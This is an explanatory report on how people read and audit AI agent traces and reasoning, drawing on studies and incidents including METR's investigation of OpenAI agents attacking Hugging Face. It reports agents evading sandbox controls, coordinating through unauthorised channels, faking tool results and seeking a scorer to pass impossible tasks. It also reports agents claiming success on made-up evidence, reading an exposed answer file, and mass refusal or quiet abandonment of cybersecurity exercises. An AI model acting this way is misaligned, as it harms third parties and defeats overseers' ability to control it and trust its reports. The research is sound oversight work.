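Missing steps are a particular problem for summaries, which leave things out by design. In the study by Bhambri and colleagues, readers gave summaries 4.54 for having no major gaps and raw traces only 3.33. But the summaries were limited to 100 words, so they must have dropped much of what the longer traces contained. Readers of the summaries had no original to compare them with, so they could only judge whether a summary made sense by itself.

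If a summary turned step 4 of the date-test trace into "The parser drops the time-zone offset, so I'll correct it there," it would get a higher rating than the garbled original. But its readers would probably conclude that the model had reached a clear diagnosis before it edited the file, and the original is much weaker evidence of that. (Whether a summary gives the model's true reasons is a further question.)

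Summaries can still help comprehension, because a person who gives up on several thousand words of raw reasoning would learn more from a short text that keeps the important steps. To test this, researchers would have to ask people who read a summary about the original trace. Palod and colleagues came closest by comparing summaries with raw traces directly, but they asked whether the answer was right, and the difference (56.2% for summaries, 60.4% for raw traces) is too small to be conclusive.

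### Visual displays

Another approach keeps the original text but improves its layout. *ReTrace* (2025), by Felder, Miller and colleagues, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases, such as defining the problem or checking a first solution, and to write a short summary of each. One display shows the phases as blocks that expand to show more detail, down to the original words. The other puts them on a timeline, where longer phases take up more space.

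Eighteen people each worked through three traces, one as raw text, one as a timeline and one as blocks. The traces came from a reading-comprehension question, a school maths problem and a logic puzzle. Participants found the timeline and block displays easier. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, the median was 20.5 for raw text, 15 for the timeline and 12.5 for the blocks. Only the difference between raw text and the blocks was statistically significant. One participant compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". All but one preferred one of the displays to raw text, but the displays didn't measurably save time.

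The gains in accuracy are less convincing. When participants estimated what share of the reasoning was checking, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either display. But the displays showed that share, so people only had to read it off. Participants also wrote better accounts of the model's strategy with the displays (a median of 1.5 out of 2, against 1 for raw text), but they could see machine-written summaries while writing.

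The displays made the correct response less obvious when participants had to find the step where the model became confident in its answer. Thirteen people got this right with the blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline. Even for this question the scoring is debatable, because four people using the displays chose a much earlier point, in the phase where the model first solves the problem, and one of them argued that everything after that was unnecessary. Nearly everyone could tell whether the model's answer was correct, with or without a display, because the problems were easy.

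### Readers of agent traces

A person following an agent also has to keep track of files, commands and results. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested eight people on traces from an agent running Qwen3.5-27B. In one task the agent trained an image classifier, and in the other it improved a prompt for answering medical questions. Participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each trace, such as what the agent had done, how long it had taken and which files it had produced. They used AgentGUI, which separates reasoning from actions and shows the run on a timeline, for one task and the agent's standard dashboard for the other.

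With AgentGUI, participants got 93% of the questions right and took 90 seconds per question, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the dashboard. They also reported less effort and frustration. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%, so the improvement in accuracy is smaller for a typical participant. The quiz was a proper test with known answers, and its material was much more realistic than a school maths problem. However, the questions specified where to look for the relevant information, so the quiz mostly measured how quickly people could find facts in the record.

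Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, had 14 researchers review two long research runs, one in an ordinary workspace with a chat and files, and the other in a workspace that added a tree of the agent's decisions. Both workspaces included the full transcript. Participants rated the agent's decisions as clearer and the review as less demanding with the tree. They were far better qualified than most participants in the other studies, but these results are again ratings, so they don't show whether the researchers understood the decisions correctly.

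Neither study tested whether readers could tell which earlier step had led the agent to a particular decision. Such a test would be harder to run than Levy and colleagues' experiment, because an agent that takes a different action also gets different tool results, which can change the rest of the run.

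## Following a whole run: hundreds of steps, shortened memory and many agents

A programmer can understand every step of a long run and still not know why it ended the way it did. Suppose the date-test agent continues for several hundred more steps. At step 12 it reads a settings file that requires the project to store all times in UTC. At step 300 it reaches its memory limit, and compaction replaces the early steps with a three-word summary, "date handling fixed". At step 410 the agent deletes a function that converts times to UTC, noting that nothing uses it. The function looks unused because a second agent on the same project has temporarily switched off the code that calls it.

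Each of these steps is easy to read. But to explain the deletion, a reader has to connect it with a file the agent opened about 400 steps earlier, notice what the summary left out, and find the other agent's log.

A full log can even mislead readers about what information the agent had at a given step. Someone who sees the settings file at step 12 may assume the agent still had its contents at step 410, when it had only the summary. Information can also be lost from one step to the next. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, the software passed earlier messages back to the model but left out its earlier hidden reasoning. A plan that appeared only in that reasoning was unavailable to the model at the next step, though people could still find it in the log.

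### How long it would take to read everything

The median step in the TraceLab recordings of coding agents generated 214 tokens. At that length, a run of 1,000 steps would generate about 160,000 words, assuming three quarters of a word per token. Someone reading 250 words a minute, a reasonable pace for easy prose, would need nearly 11 hours to read them.

This estimate is probably too low for careful reading. It leaves out the tool results, which can be much longer than the text the model generates, and it assumes that people read commands and code as quickly as they read a novel. It also allows no time for rechecking earlier steps. But a programmer looking for one particular thing could skip most of the text.

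### Failures that the scores had hidden

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 cybersecurity exercises ten times. An agent passed by finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and submitting it. Many transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words, or 40 minutes of reading. If all of them were that long, one person would need about two years of full-time work to read them.

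Staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten of the exercises, though the institute doesn't say how many transcripts they read. They then used simple programs to count message lengths, tool calls and particular phrases on a larger scale. Finally, they had GPT-4.1 check a smaller set of transcripts for statements such as claims that the task was impossible.

The most serious problem was with a model the institute calls B4. About 30% of its transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", which it usually entered into the tool for submitting flags. Someone who saw only the length of these transcripts could mistake it for persistence. They counted as failures to solve the exercise, but the model hadn't tried. For another model, B5, 31% of transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage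 policy.

Other models gave up less openly. Three would start an exercise, stop calling tools, and then recap their progress or ask an absent user for help. One long resignation message begins "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Another model got stuck repeating the same tool calls, and another kept switching approaches. Three models made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the setup called for one in nearly every message. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, though the institute had set it to "high".

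The institute can't say how many more exercises the models would have solved without these problems. Still, a low score would have been poor evidence that B4 lacked the skill, and nobody looking only at the score could have known that.

GPT-4.1 gave more reliable results when it checked one message at a time than when it read whole transcripts. This works for refusals because a refusal usually fits in one message, but it wouldn't help with the deleted UTC function, where no single message looks wrong.

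### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Several research groups have collected failed runs to find out what caused the failures. Two collections from 2025, Who&When and the failure taxonomy MAST, cover systems in which several agents work together. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Failure as a Process* that these contain 184 and 1,600 runs, respectively. They argue that such work explains what went wrong but does little to explain how a run that starts well becomes one the agent can't rescue.

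To study this, they examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models on command-line tasks. In each run they marked three points:

| Point in the run | Definition | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determines the eventual failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never gets back on track | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first observable evidence that something is wrong | About 16 |

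The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came early. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and GPT-5 carried on as if the command had worked. It spent steps 7 to 22 writing pages in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. The steps before that message would have looked sensible to anyone reading from the start. To trace the error message to its cause, a reader would have had to go back 21 steps.

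This kind of failure is common. In 58% of the runs, the agent made the decisive error because it ignored or misread information it already had, or acted on an assumption it could have checked. Unchecked assumptions were the most common single cause, at 31%. After an agent makes such an assumption, its later reasoning can be consistent and still be wrong.

Claude Opus 4.6 first drafted labels and supporting evidence for each failed run. Two people then read the complete runs and decided the final labels. They agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 for the main labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement. But two people correcting the same draft will probably agree more than two people starting from scratch, and these annotators also knew that every run had failed. The kappa values therefore don't show how reliably people could find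 the decisive error on their own.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent also made at least one error and recovered from it. So besides finding errors, a reader has to judge which one the agent failed to recover from, and that is much easier if they know how the run ended.

To test how much harder it is to detect lock-in without seeing a run's ending, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of a run and asked whether the run was already past lock-in. Its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the runs that were past lock-in. It identified 18.2% of them when told only the task's name, and 28.8% when also told the main requirements. Among runs where the agent had ignored a requirement, including the requirements raised the share it identified from 3% to 22%.

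No person took the same test, so it is unclear whether an experienced programmer would do better. These runs were also short compared with the longest commercial sessions, and they involved one agent at a time.

### Reading with a model's help

Since nobody has time to read every transcript, researchers often have a language model do the first reading. In *Introducing Docent* (2025), Meng, Huang and colleagues describe one such tool, from the research lab Transluce. A user types a question, such as whether the agent ever did anything irrelevant to the task. A language model searches the transcripts and writes a short description of each match. A large model then proposes categories for the descriptions, and a smaller one sorts them. Docent also summarises each run, and clicking on part of a summary opens the matching place in the transcript.

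The researchers used Docent on GPT-4o's attempts at InterCode, a set of beginner-level security exercises. When they grouped the reasons the agent got stuck, they noticed that it often tried to use programs that weren't installed. After they installed the missing programs and turned on internet access, the share of successful attempts rose from 68.6% to 78%, so the original score had partly reflected the test setup.

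In another set of exercises, a search for unintended shortcuts found a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the answer from a file that the test's software had accidentally exposed. When the researchers removed the answer from what the agent saw, the model failed the exercise in ten further tries. A person might have found either problem by reading, but only after getting through a lot of ordinary transcript.

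Meng and colleagues acknowledge that Docent's summaries often contain false positives. A user can catch these by following the link to the passage and seeing that the description is wrong, but when the model has missed something, there is no link to follow. If the summaries show no problems, the runs may have none, or the model may have missed them.

People also have to review what the model finds. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that deciding whether a flagged action was a defensible judgement requires knowledge of the subject, and that security teams are already struggling with false alarms. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that Anthropic monitors its internal coding agents with a layered system in which people review roughly thirty summaries a week. What those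 people know about the runs comes mostly from a model's selections and descriptions.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. They were supposed to work separately, but they left one another messages on a shared board.

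Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, so withheld reasoning was not the main obstacle. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person working full-time would need more than 30 years to read all 1,300, on the same assumptions as before. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

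| Question | What the investigators found | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack | The figure of 700 relies on a model's classification of the transcripts |
| Was the record complete? | They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them | Some transcripts had gaps or ended early, and agents also communicated elsewhere |
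| Was the record genuine? | At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, in small and obvious tests | Subtler fakes could have escaped notice |
| Did agents try to hide from people? | They reasoned often about avoiding automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding people | The model that searched for this could have missed or played down examples |

The faked tool results matter to anyone who relies on the record of actions. In one transcript, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators' first search for deception missed this tampering, and they found it only with a follow-up search specifically for it.

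#### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, so they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Analysis agents labelled the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several reasons, but when an analysis agent picked one main motive for each, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%.

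The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and seemed to hope that something useful would turn up. The labels are also based on the reasons the agents stated in their reasoning, which may not be the real ones.

The evidence that the agents knew the attack was outside their task is firmer. The investigators found agents stating this in their reasoning and none concluding that the attack was part of the task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part, so it should continue.

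#### Putting the agents' records together

The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts left out most of the agents involved. They sampled 15 messages about the attack and could find the sender of only three, though OpenAI later found six with a more detailed search. They could work out how the large joint projects had developed only on their third visit, after OpenAI had supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set.

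The investigators also met words whose meaning they could not have settled by rereading a single message more carefully. They took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects until they read more transcripts and found that it was part of an agent's name. They never worked out what one agent meant by a request to "bind" a "forge".

The runs were also harder to follow because the agents' working environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent found messages it had sent before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. The message board was a better record of what the agent did in that period than its transcript was.

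OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The investigators' evidence supports this, since that model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. But OpenAI had deactivated the model, so the investigators couldn't re-run it to find out what would have changed its behaviour. They also don't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12. OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

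Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, before the attack, and that responders traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. They had to judge the board without knowing how the agents would later use it, though it looks like an obvious warning in hindsight.

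#### Errors by the model readers

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages that were often hard to follow, and the investigators had to take much of this material on trust. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took some time to notice the first mistake, and they expect that others remain. They also say they could never have covered so much material in the time they had without AI assistance.

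GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description, and the analysis agent didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent was lying, but they couldn't rule it out, and GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the attack.

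### Reviewers who start from the agent's report

Human reviewers, even sharp ones, can also adopt an agent's point of view. A coding agent usually hands over its work with an explanation of what it did and why. According to Help Net Security's account of an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a reviewer who reads this explanation tends to go along with the agent's stated intent, which makes the review less independent.

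In the date-test trace, a reviewer who reads the final report first will probably look for a time-zone fix in the code, find something that fits, and approve it. Starting with the actions would make the reviewer more likely to notice the missing test run.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to an imaginary AI company, which the researchers pieced together from public documents. They look for hazards that arise from how people, software and company rules interact, including "automation bias in code review", or too much deference to a machine's output. Their work gives a plausible reason to worry about anchoring on the agent's report, but they didn't test any reviewers, so it doesn't measure how often this happens or how many mistakes it causes.

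The same approach points to a slower version of the problem, in which agents write more of a company's code, tests and documentation, and reviewers start to use that material to judge what is normal. If the agents consistently miss some kind of error, the tests they write can miss it too.

There is better evidence that agents' reports can be badly wrong. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, and that it usually began doing so at or after the point where the run could no longer succeed. A confident report is therefore weak evidence that a run went well. Reviewers could look at the changes and test results before reading the agent's explanation. This takes little effort, though neither of these two studies tested whether it improves reviews.

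## Recognising reading before acting in the record of actions

A program can also find reading before acting, which helps when there are thousands of runs. It labels every tool call with a type, such as read, search, edit or test, then counts how often a sequence that a researcher has defined occurs, such as a read of a file followed later by an edit of the same file. The counting is exact, but the researcher's choice of types and sequence can change the result a lot.

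### Giving each action a type

Classifying an action is easy when the agent uses a dedicated tool for opening or editing files. It is harder with shell commands, which made up most of the tool calls in the TraceLab recordings. For example, `cat parser.py` prints a file's contents, so it is a read, even though the log lists it as a shell command.

nilenso's *Trajectory shapes* shows how much this matters. It sorts 1,460 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 into types using fixed rules about tools, commands and file names. By its counts, about a fifth of each model's file reads went through shell commands or short scripts. A program that counted only the dedicated reading tool would miss all of these.

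Researchers also disagree about what counts as reading. The command `grep` looks for a word in a set of files and usually prints the lines that contain it. nilenso counts this as a search. In *A Time-Based Visualization for Agent-Based Codebase Interactions*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula count it as reading unless the agent asked only for file names. Both choices are reasonable, since an agent that sees the matching lines has read a small part of the file. But an agent that searches a lot will seem to read more under the second definition, so counts from different studies aren't directly comparable.

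Some rules depend on how the agent names its files. Under nilenso's rules, creating a file with a name like `reproduce_bug.py` counts as reproducing a bug, but creating the same script as `test_bug.py` counts as checking a fix.

### Two measures of reading before editing

The simplest measure is the read-to-edit ratio, which can cover a run, a week or any other period:

read-to-edit ratio = number of file reads ÷ number of file edits

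Another measure, the read-first share, takes account of which file the agent edited and when:

read-first share = edits to files the agent had already opened ÷ all edits

In the date-test run, the agent opened two files and then edited one of them twice. Its ratio is 1.0 and its read-first share is 100%.

An agent can look more careful than another by its ratio but less careful by its read-first share. Suppose one agent reads a file 12 times, edits it once, and then makes one edit to each of three files it never opened. Its ratio is 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0, but its read-first share is 1 ÷ 4 = 25%. A second agent opens four files once each and then edits each of them once, which gives a ratio of 1.0 and a share of 100%.

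This happens because the ratio doesn't account for the order of the actions or the files they apply to. It would still be 3.0 if the first agent had made all four edits before reading anything. The ratio also drops when an agent splits one large edit into several small ones, even if it reads just as much.

The read-first share is closer to what people usually mean by reading before acting, but it also depends on the researcher's choices. One is how old a read can be and still count. The agent in the earlier example read a settings file at step 12 and lost its contents in the compaction at step 300. If it had edited that file at step 410, the edit would be read-first in a count over the whole run, but not in one that restarted after each compaction. The researcher also has to decide how to treat files the agent created itself or saw only through a search.

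### What studies of coding agents recognise

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, studied 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents called RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. They split the runs into 2,822 rounds, each with a thought, an action and a result. They sorted the actions into eight categories:

- explore (list, navigate or read files)
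- locate the relevant code
- search
- reproduce the bug
- generate a fix
- run tests
- refactor (tidy the code)
- explain

A program assigned each tool it recognised to a category. One researcher labelled most of the rest by hand and discussed the unclear cases with colleagues. About 8% of the actions fitted no category, and the study left them out.

OpenHands clearly gathered information before acting. Exploring and searching made up about half of its actions in the first fifth of a run, while fixing, reproducing and testing made up about three quarters in the last fifth. AutoCodeRover also spent the first half of its runs mostly searching, locating code and explaining. By contrast, about half of RepairAgent's actions in the first fifth were already fixes and tests. These figures show the general order of work, but not whether an agent had opened the particular file it changed, because "explore"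 covers listing a folder as well as reading a file.

Bouzenia and Pradel also compared each action with the thought just before it. The two matched in 96.3% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent. A mismatch would be, for example, a thought about writing a fix followed by a request for documentation. So a reader who saw only these agents' actions would rarely have got a different idea of what the agent was doing at a given step than one who also read the thoughts. This doesn't show that the thoughts caused the actions. The agents are also old, and RepairAgent ran on GPT-3.5, so the match could be better or worse for current models.

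Labelling thousands of runs by hand isn't practical. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) used fixed rules to label 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The rules use 13 types of label, many of which combine an action with its result. For example, a clean edit and an edit that causes a syntax error get different labels.

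The researchers illustrate this with a one-line bug in Django, a web framework. Using the same agent software, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions and GPT-4 took 36. Claude browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it repeatedly, causing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests. The researchers summarise Claude's run as "understand > reproduce > fix > verify". For the "understand" step, their rules can detect that an agent opened a file or searched for something, but not that it understood what it found.

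The timing of an agent's first edit was remarkably stable. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on every task. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in OpenHands, waited until about step 9.5, whether the fix was small or large. So reading first seems to be more of a habit than a response to the task. (Whether the habit helps is a separate question.)

Agents may read before acting partly because of their instructions. The agent software in nilenso's benchmark runs suggests finding and reading the relevant code first. nilenso also looked at sessions by a programmer whose standard prompt told the agent to read all related files in full and not to change anything until asked. Claude's first edit came 47% of the way through these sessions, compared with 35% in the benchmark runs. The sessions also used newer Claude models and different software, so the prompt may not be the only reason for the difference.

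Measuring progress as a percentage of the run can also be misleading. nilenso reports that Sonnet 4.5 started editing 35% of the way through a benchmark run and GPT-5 at 50%, and concludes that GPT-5 starts much later. But Sonnet's runs averaged 77.5 steps and GPT-5's averaged 59.5, so editing started at roughly step 27 for Sonnet and step 30 for GPT-5. Most of the apparent difference comes from Sonnet spending longer on checks after it finished editing.

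#### Similar scores, different actions

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) built TraceProbe, a tool to compare agents that solve about the same number of tasks. They ran five combinations of model and agent software on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 2,500 runs. TraceProbe sorts actions into nine types: reading files, writing files, searching, running commands, planning, navigating, fetching material, starting another agent, and reasoning. It also labels the outcome of each action, such as whether an edit survived to the end of the run.

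Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate but worked quite differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 77.4% | 78.4% |
| Tool calls per task | 25 | 41 |
| Edits that survived, as a share of actions | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| Actions that failed | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Reads and searches outside the files in the reference fix, as a share of actions | 17.6% | 14.3% |

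(All rows except the first are medians per task.)

The last row can be computed only with the project's actual fix, which TraceProbe uses to decide which files were relevant. It is therefore unsuitable for everyday work, where the fix isn't known yet. It may also be unfair to careful agents, since a programmer often has to read a file that turns out not to need changing.

The software that runs the model also affects these patterns. Shu and colleagues also ran Opus 4.6 in two programs, Claude Code and OpenCode, on 266 harder tasks. The agent read the same file at least three times within ten actions, without editing it in between, in 16.9% of the Claude Code runs and 43.6% of the OpenCode runs. An update to the agent software could therefore change how often an agent reads files even if the model stays the same.

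Shu and colleagues call this pattern "re-read churn". They define a "search loop" as at least ten reads or searches in a row with no edit or test in between. The agent that read one file 12 times before editing it would trigger both warnings, although its read-to-edit ratio of 3.0 looks healthy. Search loops appeared in 45.2% of the main set of runs. Some of these agents were probably stuck and others were probably reading carefully. The definition doesn't distinguish between them, but the word "loop" suggests that they were all stuck.

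### The Claude Code logs

In April 2026, these measures became part of a public argument about whether Claude Code had got worse. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Stella Laurenzo, who works on AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Anthropic's bug tracker on 2 April, saying that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering.

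The figures came from *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), by benvanik, an engineer who kept logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed the logs and wrote up the results. The logs run from 30 January to 1 April, during which Anthropic stopped showing users the model's reasoning text.

| Period | Read-to-edit ratio | Edits to files not recently read | Reasoning hidden |
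|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% (72 edits) | None |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% (3,476 edits) | None until 5 March, then up to 25% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% (5,028 edits) | 58% on 8 March, all from 12 March |

The third column is 100% minus the read-first share, which fell from 93.8% to 66.3%. "Recently" means within the model's "recent tool history", and the analysis doesn't specify how far back that goes. Since both measures moved in the same direction, the drop in the ratio can't be fully explained by Claude rereading files less often or splitting its edits into smaller pieces. In these logs, Claude also edited more files that it hadn't recently opened.

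The early period contains much less work than the later ones. If 72 edits were 6.2% of the total, there were about 1,160 edits before 13 February, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. The ratio also varied a lot from week to week. Its largest fall, from 21.8 in the first, incomplete week to 6.3 in the second, came within what benvanik calls the good period.

#### How the press read the ratio

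The ratio is the total number of reads divided by the total number of edits, but several news reports misunderstood it. Claw Times called it the average number of code reads before making edits, and Longport described it as the number of file reads before each edit. KOCPC went furthest, claiming that the model read "an average of 6.6 related files per edit", including header files and tests. A ratio of 6.6 could come from one file that the agent opened repeatedly, and some of the reads could have come after the edits.

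This mistake is easy to make, and benvanik's analysis encourages it. The analysis defines the ratio correctly but introduces it by saying that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it". By its own figures, though, about two thirds of edits between 8 and 23 March were to files the model had recently read.

#### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

The analysis also concludes that Claude was reasoning less, although most of the reasoning text was missing from the logs. It bases this on the "signature" that comes with each block of reasoning. People can't read this string of characters, but it stays in the log when the reasoning text is hidden.

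For 7,146 blocks, the logs contained both the signature and the text. Longer texts had longer signatures, with a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would be an exact straight-line relationship. The length of a signature could therefore be used to estimate the length of the missing text. For example, a signature of 1,464 characters corresponds to about 553 characters of reasoning.

The estimated median length of the reasoning was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 after 12 March, when all of it was hidden. Nearly all of the decline came before Anthropic hid any of it.

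A correlation of 0.971 is very strong, but the method assumes that the relationship between signatures and text stayed the same after the text disappeared. It's also unclear whether "text" means the full reasoning or a summary. Claude 4 models normally return a summary, so the method would probably be estimating how long a summary would have been. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable, but the fall from 2,200 to 720 is large enough that Claude probably was reasoning less, though shorter reasoning isn't necessarily worse.

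#### Anthropic's replies

Boris Cherny, from Anthropic's Claude Code team, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the change that hid the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model reasoned. He said it made Claude Code faster because Anthropic no longer had to produce summaries. He added that when Claude analysed the logs, it might have taken missing reasoning text as a sign that no reasoning had happened.

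The first part of this fits benvanik's figures, since the estimated length of the reasoning hardly changed when it was hidden. The second part is less convincing, because the analysis did not treat hidden reasoning as absent and dated most of the decline to February, when the text was still visible.

Cherny accepted that two other changes could have affected how long Claude reasoned. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. On 3 March, Claude Code lowered its default effort setting to medium. Cherny said that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully and users could reverse them.

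In a later comment about five transcripts from a different user, bcherny gave an explanation that went beyond display and defaults. This user had set effort to high for every request, but Claude had still made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages, on turns where it had not reasoned at all. The data, bcherny said, pointed to adaptive thinking giving too little reasoning to some turns, and bcherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated.

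Anthropic published its official account on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer, and most final answers to 100 | 16 April | 20 April |

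Cherny had dated the first change a day earlier. Anthropic says it never makes its models worse on purpose and its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Of the changes, the deletion of reasoning bears most directly on reading before editing, because Claude could continue a task after losing its record of why it had made earlier edits and tool calls. Anthropic says this led to forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

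#### What could have caused the drop

None of these three changes can explain the drop in February. The read-to-edit ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change. The bug overlaps only with the last week of the logs, and the instruction about length came after the logs ended. Lower effort may have contributed to the smaller decline in March.

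Hiding the reasoning is also a poor explanation, even though benvanik's analysis claims that it "correlates precisely" with the loss of quality. The hiding began on 5 March, after both the ratio and the estimated length of the reasoning had fallen steeply.

Adaptive thinking fits the dates much better. It became the default a week before the ratio reached 2.8, and Cherny's later comment suggests that it sometimes gave the model too little time to reason. But it arrived with Opus 4.6, so the later logs may come from a different model as well as a different setting, and their effects can't be separated using the logs.

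The work also changed, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February to between five and more than ten sessions across ten projects in early March. About a quarter of March's requests came from agents that other agents had started. If one agent reads a file and another edits it, a program that checks each agent's log separately will record an edit without a read. Such miscounts may have affected the March figures, but by benvanik's account the expansion came too late to explain the drop in February. A project can also need less reading once the agent has moved from exploring the code to writing it.

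The analysis itself may be unreliable. Claude had deleted the January logs that contained much of benvanik's work, so there is little to compare February with. Some of the counts are also inconsistent. The percentages in the table of edits imply roughly 16,000 tool calls by 12 February, but the analysis lists only about 1,600 requests to the model for January and February combined. That would be about ten tool calls per request, compared with a TraceLab average of about 1.2.

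Another of its figures, which TechRadar repeated, comes from a script that caught Claude giving up early or avoiding responsibility. The script was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the analysis says that benvanik did not need such a script in the good period, so the script may not have been running then.

The logs are good evidence that one engineer's agents read less before editing in March than in early February. They are much weaker evidence about the cause, because several things changed at once and nobody ran the same tasks under the old and new conditions. A fair test would run Opus 4.6 on the same tasks many times, half with adaptive thinking on and half with it off, and compare how often it read before editing. Users could have run this test without access to the hidden reasoning, because they could switch the setting themselves.

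## Whether human-like steps do the same work for an agent

The complaint about Claude Code assumed that an agent does worse work when it reads less before editing. That would be a reasonable thing to say about a programmer. To say it about an agent, people usually rely on an inference like this one:

1. People read a file before changing it because they need information from it.
2. The agent read the file before changing it.
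3. Therefore, the agent read the file because it needed information from it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is only about people. The inference also needs a premise that whatever makes people read first makes agents read first, and there are other possible causes. The agent's instructions may tell it to read first, or its software may refuse to edit a file it hasn't opened. The model may also have picked up the sequence from examples of programmers' work and repeat it whether or not it needs the contents. (The first premise is a little generous to people too, since programmers sometimes open files out of habit.)

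### Two runs with the same actions

Suppose the date-test agent runs twice. Both times it opens the failing test, opens the parser, changes one line of the parser and runs the tests, which pass.

In the first run, the user says only that a date test is failing. The parser stores time-zone offsets in minutes, and the agent's new line uses minutes. If the parser had stored them in seconds, the new line would have used seconds. In the second run, the user pastes in the faulty line and a correction. The agent opens the parser anyway, but it would have made the same edit whatever else the file contained.

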